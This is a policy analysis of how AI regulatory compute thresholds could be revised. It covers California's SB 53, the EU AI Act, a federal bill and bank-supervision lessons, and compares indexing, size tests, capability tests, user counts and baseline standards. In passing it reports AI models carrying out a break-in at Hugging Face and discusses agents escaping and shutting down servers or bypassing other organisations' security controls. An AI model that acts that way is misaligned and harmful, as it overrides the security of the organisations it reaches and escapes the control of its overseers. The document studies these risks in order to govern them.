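A fall in the compute that a dangerous ability requires is harder to notice than a break-in, because it is gradual and companies keep the figures secret. It also continues while lawmakers deliberate. Suppose an ability now requires 10^26 FLOP and a new threshold will apply in 17 months. To cover the ability on its first day, the threshold could be no higher than:

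If the requirement falls threefold a year: 10^26 ÷ 3^(17/12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If it falls tenfold a year: 10^26 ÷ 10^(17/12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which making a rule early may entrench a bad policy, but making it late leaves people unprotected.

| Method | Who starts it | Information needed | Time to take effect after a decision | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
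| New California law | Legislators or the governor | Enough to win a vote | Until the next January, or at once with a two-thirds vote | Up under industry pressure, down after an incident |
| SB 53's yearly review | Department of Technology | Evidence about leading models and other laws | Needs a new law | Follows the leading models |
| EU delegated act | European Commission | Evidence about the state of the art | Three to six months | Probably up |
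| EU designation | Commission, or its scientific panel | Evidence about one model | No fixed wait | Adds models |
| Automatic index | Nobody | A reliable yearly measure | None | Depends on the index |
| Expiry date | Nobody | None until the date approaches | None | Depends on what expires |

### New laws and California's yearly review

A new law can change the threshold, the trigger and the duties at once, but legislators usually need a public reason to act. Without one, most of the pressure on them comes from companies that want fewer duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the legislature narrowed SB 53 in 2025 to address opponents' concerns. It raised the revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Kuang reports that the governor's order,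 issued a year later after the break-in, revived parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 requires a yearly report in which the Department of Technology recommends whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Its recommendations will have no legal force unless the legislature passes a bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change, by regulation, which developers the law covered, but the legislature replaced that power with the yearly report.

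This replacement made revision much slower. A state agency in California must allow 45 days for public comment on a regulation and normally has a year to complete it. The California Department of Technology accepted outside comments for its first report only until 1 June 2026, before the break-in and before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. The department can still consider these events itself, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence. But if a researcher sent in evidence on 2 June and the department used it in its second report, due in January 2028, any resulting law would normally take effect in January 2029, two years and seven months after the researcher sent it.

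The law tells the department to aim for definitions that cover models "at the frontier" and developers that are "well-resourced". Definitions with these aims would change with the leading models, regardless of how dangerous the others have become. If the leading models of 2028 take 10^28 FLOP to train, the department could recommend a higher threshold even though models below it can do everything that worried legislators in 2025. For now, the aim of covering models at the frontier supports a lower threshold, because Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some of them.

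The department must also weigh five considerations:

- definitions in federal law and international standards;
- comments from academics, industry, open-source developers and governments;
- how early a developer can tell whether it is covered;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

Training compute is a simple measure that developers can plan around, but outsiders cannot verify it. A company's revenue is easier to check. The department must adopt a federal definition where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes, so a federal threshold of 10^26 operations would make it harder for the department to recommend a lower one for California.

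*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on which SB 53 is based, called for a review every year or whenever a major advance occurred, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. SB 53 kept only the yearly review.

### The EU's two powers

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole text. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to do this when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks, so that test scores could count as well as compute. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and they can extend this period by another three.

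Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons to change the threshold, but the two can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms make a given ability possible with less compute, which is an argument for a lower threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers train models above 10^25 FLOP, which is an argument for a higher threshold if the tier is only for the most advanced models.

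The threshold was more than two and a half years old and still unchanged on 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. An internal list of the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi also points out that companies want predictable rules, which is a reason not to change the threshold often. The formal procedure takes only three to six months, so most of the delay has been in deciding whether to use it.

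The European Commission can designate individual models for the top tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Designation could therefore help cover a small model that works well as an agent, which training compute would underrate. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier. No reliable public source shows that it has designated any model below the threshold.

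The Commission has few people to look for candidates. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If they divided up the roughly 1,500 open language models that Lambert and Brand track, each would have about 42, not counting the closed models in the top tier. The unit will therefore depend on researchers, companies and the scientific panel to tell it which models to examine.

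### Discretion in bank supervision

American bank supervision is an example of how regulators use this kind of discretion. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion if it saw a risk to the financial system or to the bank itself. The Fed used this power sparingly, and its 2019 rules gave most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion much lighter requirements.

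Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The Fed could have applied stricter rules to a bank of that size, but it was still under the lighter ones when it failed on 10 March 2023. The bank had passed $100 billion in 2021, but because of transition periods, its first Fed stress test, a simulation of losses in a crisis, would not have taken place until 2024.

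In the Fed's review, published that April, Vice Chair Michael Barr held the bank's managers and directors responsible for failing to manage its risks. He also criticised the Fed's supervisors for not understanding how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and for not making it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr concluded that the lighter rules and a less assertive approach had both made supervision less effective.

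One of the older rules would have required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Fed staff estimated that the bank would have been 9 per cent short in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023, so the rule would have revealed a problem months before the failure. It might not have saved the bank, because depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Barr accepted that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, blamed poor supervision more than the looser rules.

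The case is discouraging for AI designation because the Fed had advantages that AI regulators lack. It had examiners assigned to the bank, detailed accounts and decades of experience, but it still acted too slowly when the bank tripled in size in two years. Use of a popular AI model can grow much faster. One remedy is to set a deadline for the decision. For example, the law could give the Commission three months to designate a model or publish reasons for not doing so once the model reaches 10,000 business users, the number at which the AI Act presumes a high impact.

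The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and choose the level that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, so the official could conclude that it is too high but be unable to lower it.

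The bill is stricter than SB 53 about incidents because it would count the loss of control of a frontier model, or the theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. It could cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Automatic indexes and expiry dates

Indexing changes a threshold automatically, using a formula written into the law. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047) would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation each year. This protects small companies from entering a tier merely because prices have risen. But it would have widened the coverage gap over time, because chips become cheaper and a model would have needed more compute each year to reach the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

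Legislators could index the compute threshold itself, but they would first have to choose between covering a fixed level of ability and covering the leading models. To cover a fixed ability, the threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient. To cover only the leading models, it must rise with the largest training runs. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, three years would give:

Fixed ability, requirement falls threefold a year: 10^26 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

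Fixed ability, requirement falls tenfold a year: 10^26 ÷ 10³ = 10^23

Leading models, largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year: 10^26 × 4.6³ ≈ 9.7 × 10^27

The highest result is almost 100,000 times the lowest. A threshold of 10^23 would also cover hundreds of models, many of them harmless, so an index that tracks a fixed level of ability would need a second condition to protect small developers.

Indexing a threshold works best with an official figure that nobody disputes. The EU's Digital Services Act sets its threshold at 45 million users, about 10 per cent of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5 per cent. Governments publish no comparable figure for progress in training methods, and researchers' estimates range from a twofold to a 200-fold improvement each year.

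Expiry dates force legislators to choose between renewing a provision and letting it lapse. If a safety duty lapses, developers no longer have to comply with it, whereas if an exemption lapses, more developers have to comply with the law. For instance, a law could lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 on a set date unless legislators vote to keep the higher one. Developers would then have a reason to give legislators evidence that the higher threshold is still safe.

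An expiry date can also limit the damage from federal pre-emption, which stops states from enforcing their own laws. The Great American AI Act, another draft federal bill, would pre-empt state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could legislate again afterwards, but if the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, it would be a thousandth of its original level by then.

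### A lower threshold for large developers

Revising a threshold assumes that training compute is still the right trigger. The smallest change to current law would combine a lower compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The spending test would cover well-funded companies that have not yet earned much.

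The proposal would also require a covered developer to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to the public, including any below 10^25 FLOP. A company that develops models above the threshold could therefore not avoid reporting on a small model by distilling it from a large one.

David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 would hurt start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his October warning that a bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reports that he also argues large companies can absorb the costs more easily, so the rule would give them an advantage over smaller rivals. Anthropic is one of those large companies and would benefit if he were right.

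If the bill includes the size tests, most of this objection no longer applies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can afford. But a start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would be covered only if its AI revenue grew to $500 million or its research spending to $1 billion. Sacks could reply that successful start-ups grow and that a future agency might remove the size tests. However, a company with $500 million in revenue is not small, and Congress could write the tests into the law so that only Congress could remove them.

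A more serious gap is that the proposal would miss the leading open-weight models of early 2026, which Epoch AI estimates were below even the lower threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

### Capability tests that a federal body keeps current

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to skip that interim stage. It proposes that CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, consult companies, define frontier models by the dangerous things they can do, and update the definition regularly. The draft Great American AI Act would also expand CAISI's role, making it the government's technical authority on frontier AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

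The main difficulty is that good enough tests may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a federal plan from OpenAI, saying that it sets out federal pre-emption in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors on which the rest of the plan depends. A small developer might also have to pay for a full set of tests only to learn that its model is exempt. The results come too late to guide security during training.

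The law could reduce these costs by exempting models below a low compute threshold unless CAISI found a reason to test one. CAISI could also download open-weight models and test them itself, as it has done with Chinese models, so their developers would pay nothing unless a model proved dangerous. If one did, CAISI could warn software companies and hospitals about what the model could do.

Congress would also have to decide whether to measure ability in absolute terms or relative to the best models. The Center for Data Innovation wants the tier to stay relatively small. Under an absolute test it would grow, because once one model can write working attacks on a web browser, many later ones will be able to as well. A relative test would keep the tier small, but each year it would drop older models that were as dangerous as before. Users might have better defences by then, if they had used the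 time to prepare.

### Duties on companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. Ball has since joined OpenAI, as Ziosi notes. A company would be covered based on a feature such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, and its duties would apply to all of its AI work. It could not escape these duties by stopping a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP or by using more inference compute. A regulator also would not need to know how much compute had gone into the models that broke into Hugging Face.

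OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 is only a partial fix. According to Constantin, it would require developers to monitor frontier models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover an agent that escaped and shut down a company's servers without reading anything. It would also exclude any incident with a model trained using less than 10^26 operations.

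Company-based duties are well suited to overseeing internal work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation require embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who can follow all of a company's research is more likely to notice a dangerous small model than one who sees only the models above a threshold.

A spending trigger could miss a small company that uses efficient methods to train a dangerous model. This objection is strongest for open-weight models, since one release can give millions of people access to a model. The trigger can also cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that spends over $1 billion on self-driving software.

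Ball and Ramakrishnan's supporters can reply that the largest spenders are still likely to discover most new dangers first, and that the law can exclude specialised research. To cover efficient small companies, the law would need a second trigger based on a model's abilities. The FRONTIER Act combines company and model triggers in a way that narrows coverage, because its heavier duties apply only to companies that spend heavily *and* have a model above 10^26. Covering companies that meet *either* condition would close more of the gap but would require more companies to comply.

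### Number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act shortens the time it takes to notice a change by requiring platforms and search engines to count their own users and publish the figure at least every six months. The Commission designates services that reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, and their extra duties begin four months later. A chatbot can easily reach that number. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU.

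Companies may dispute which users to count. Zalando, an online clothes shop, argued that only people who saw products from outside sellers should count, which would have reduced its figure of 83 million. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users had not seen such products. AI companies could similarly dispute whether to count people who use a model through another company's app.

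The main objection to a user threshold is that popularity does not measure catastrophic risk. One person can use an unpopular model to design a weapon that a homework assistant with 50 million users may be unable to help design. Such a threshold therefore cannot replace capability tests for catastrophic risk. It is better suited to duties such as reporting incidents and protecting children, because the common harms they prevent increase with use.

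A tier based on number of users would exclude most small developers, but not all. Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012. The tier's duties would therefore have to be light enough for a company whose user base had grown faster than its staff, or allow it time to comply.

A regulator could count the users of each product built on an open-weight model and place duties on the company that runs the product. Airbnb, for example, knows how many guests talk to its Qwen-based assistant, even though Alibaba, Qwen's developer, does not. This approach would cover much of the ordinary use of open-weight models, but not private use by criminals.

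### Baseline standards for every developer

In California's November 2026 recommendations, the Governor proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, which would avoid the need to choose a threshold for the most basic duties. The state would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, it could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

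Cost is the obvious problem. If independent testing costs $200,000 a year, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent of it on testing. If "AI company" included every firm that fine-tunes a model, the law could apply to thousands of businesses that pose no catastrophic risk. Sacks's objection would also be hardest to answer under such a law, because it would have no size test to protect start-ups.

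The state could reduce the cost by requiring less of companies with less capable models. Every developer might have to protect its systems, name someone to receive warnings and report serious incidents, while only those whose models failed a cheap screening test would have to pay for a full audit. The state could also wait to require a safeguard until a version existed that took few resources to run. Google did this with encryption, which it did not require on slow phones until it had Adiantum, a faster encryption method.

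California also needs enough auditors. According to Moses, the state must set criteria for its independent verification organisations by May 2027, but its registry of AI auditors does not start until 2029. The governor has ordered agencies to speed up both. If mandatory testing began in January 2028 without the registry, companies would have to choose auditors before its standards for independence applied.

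Open-weight models would be the hardest to control. The state could require a developer in California to test a model before releasing its weights, but it would have little power over an anonymous fine-tuner or a foreign company that does no business in California. An emergency shutdown would not affect downloaded copies. Supporters can reply that much ordinary use goes through companies the state can regulate, and that attackers with their own copies are a problem under every proposal.

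The next table applies the five proposals to the six test models from the earlier comparison of laws. As before, each developer earns more than $500 million a year, and here we assume all of that revenue comes from AI.

| Test model | 10^25 FLOP plus size test | Capability test | Company spending of $1 billion | 45 million users | Baseline for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap open-weight model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | If dangerous | Depends on spending | Only products built on it | Yes, if the state can reach the developer |
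| Small distilled model, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | In risk reports, if the developer also has a larger model | If dangerous | Probably | If popular | Yes |
| 2024 model still in wide use, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | If still dangerous by the current standard | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Another company's fine-tuned version, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Unclear | If dangerous | Depends on the fine-tuner | If popular | Yes, if fine-tuners count |
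| Top-performing model, 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Very probably | Probably | If popular | Yes |
| Popular model, 10^24 FLOP, 200 million users | No | Probably not | Depends on spending | Yes, if enough are in the territory | Yes |

Only the baseline applies to nearly every model, and it would have to be the lightest of the five to be affordable. A capability test is the only one that could place heavier duties on the cheap open-weight model because of what the model can do. CAISI or another body would have to test the model first, preferably before its developer released the weights.
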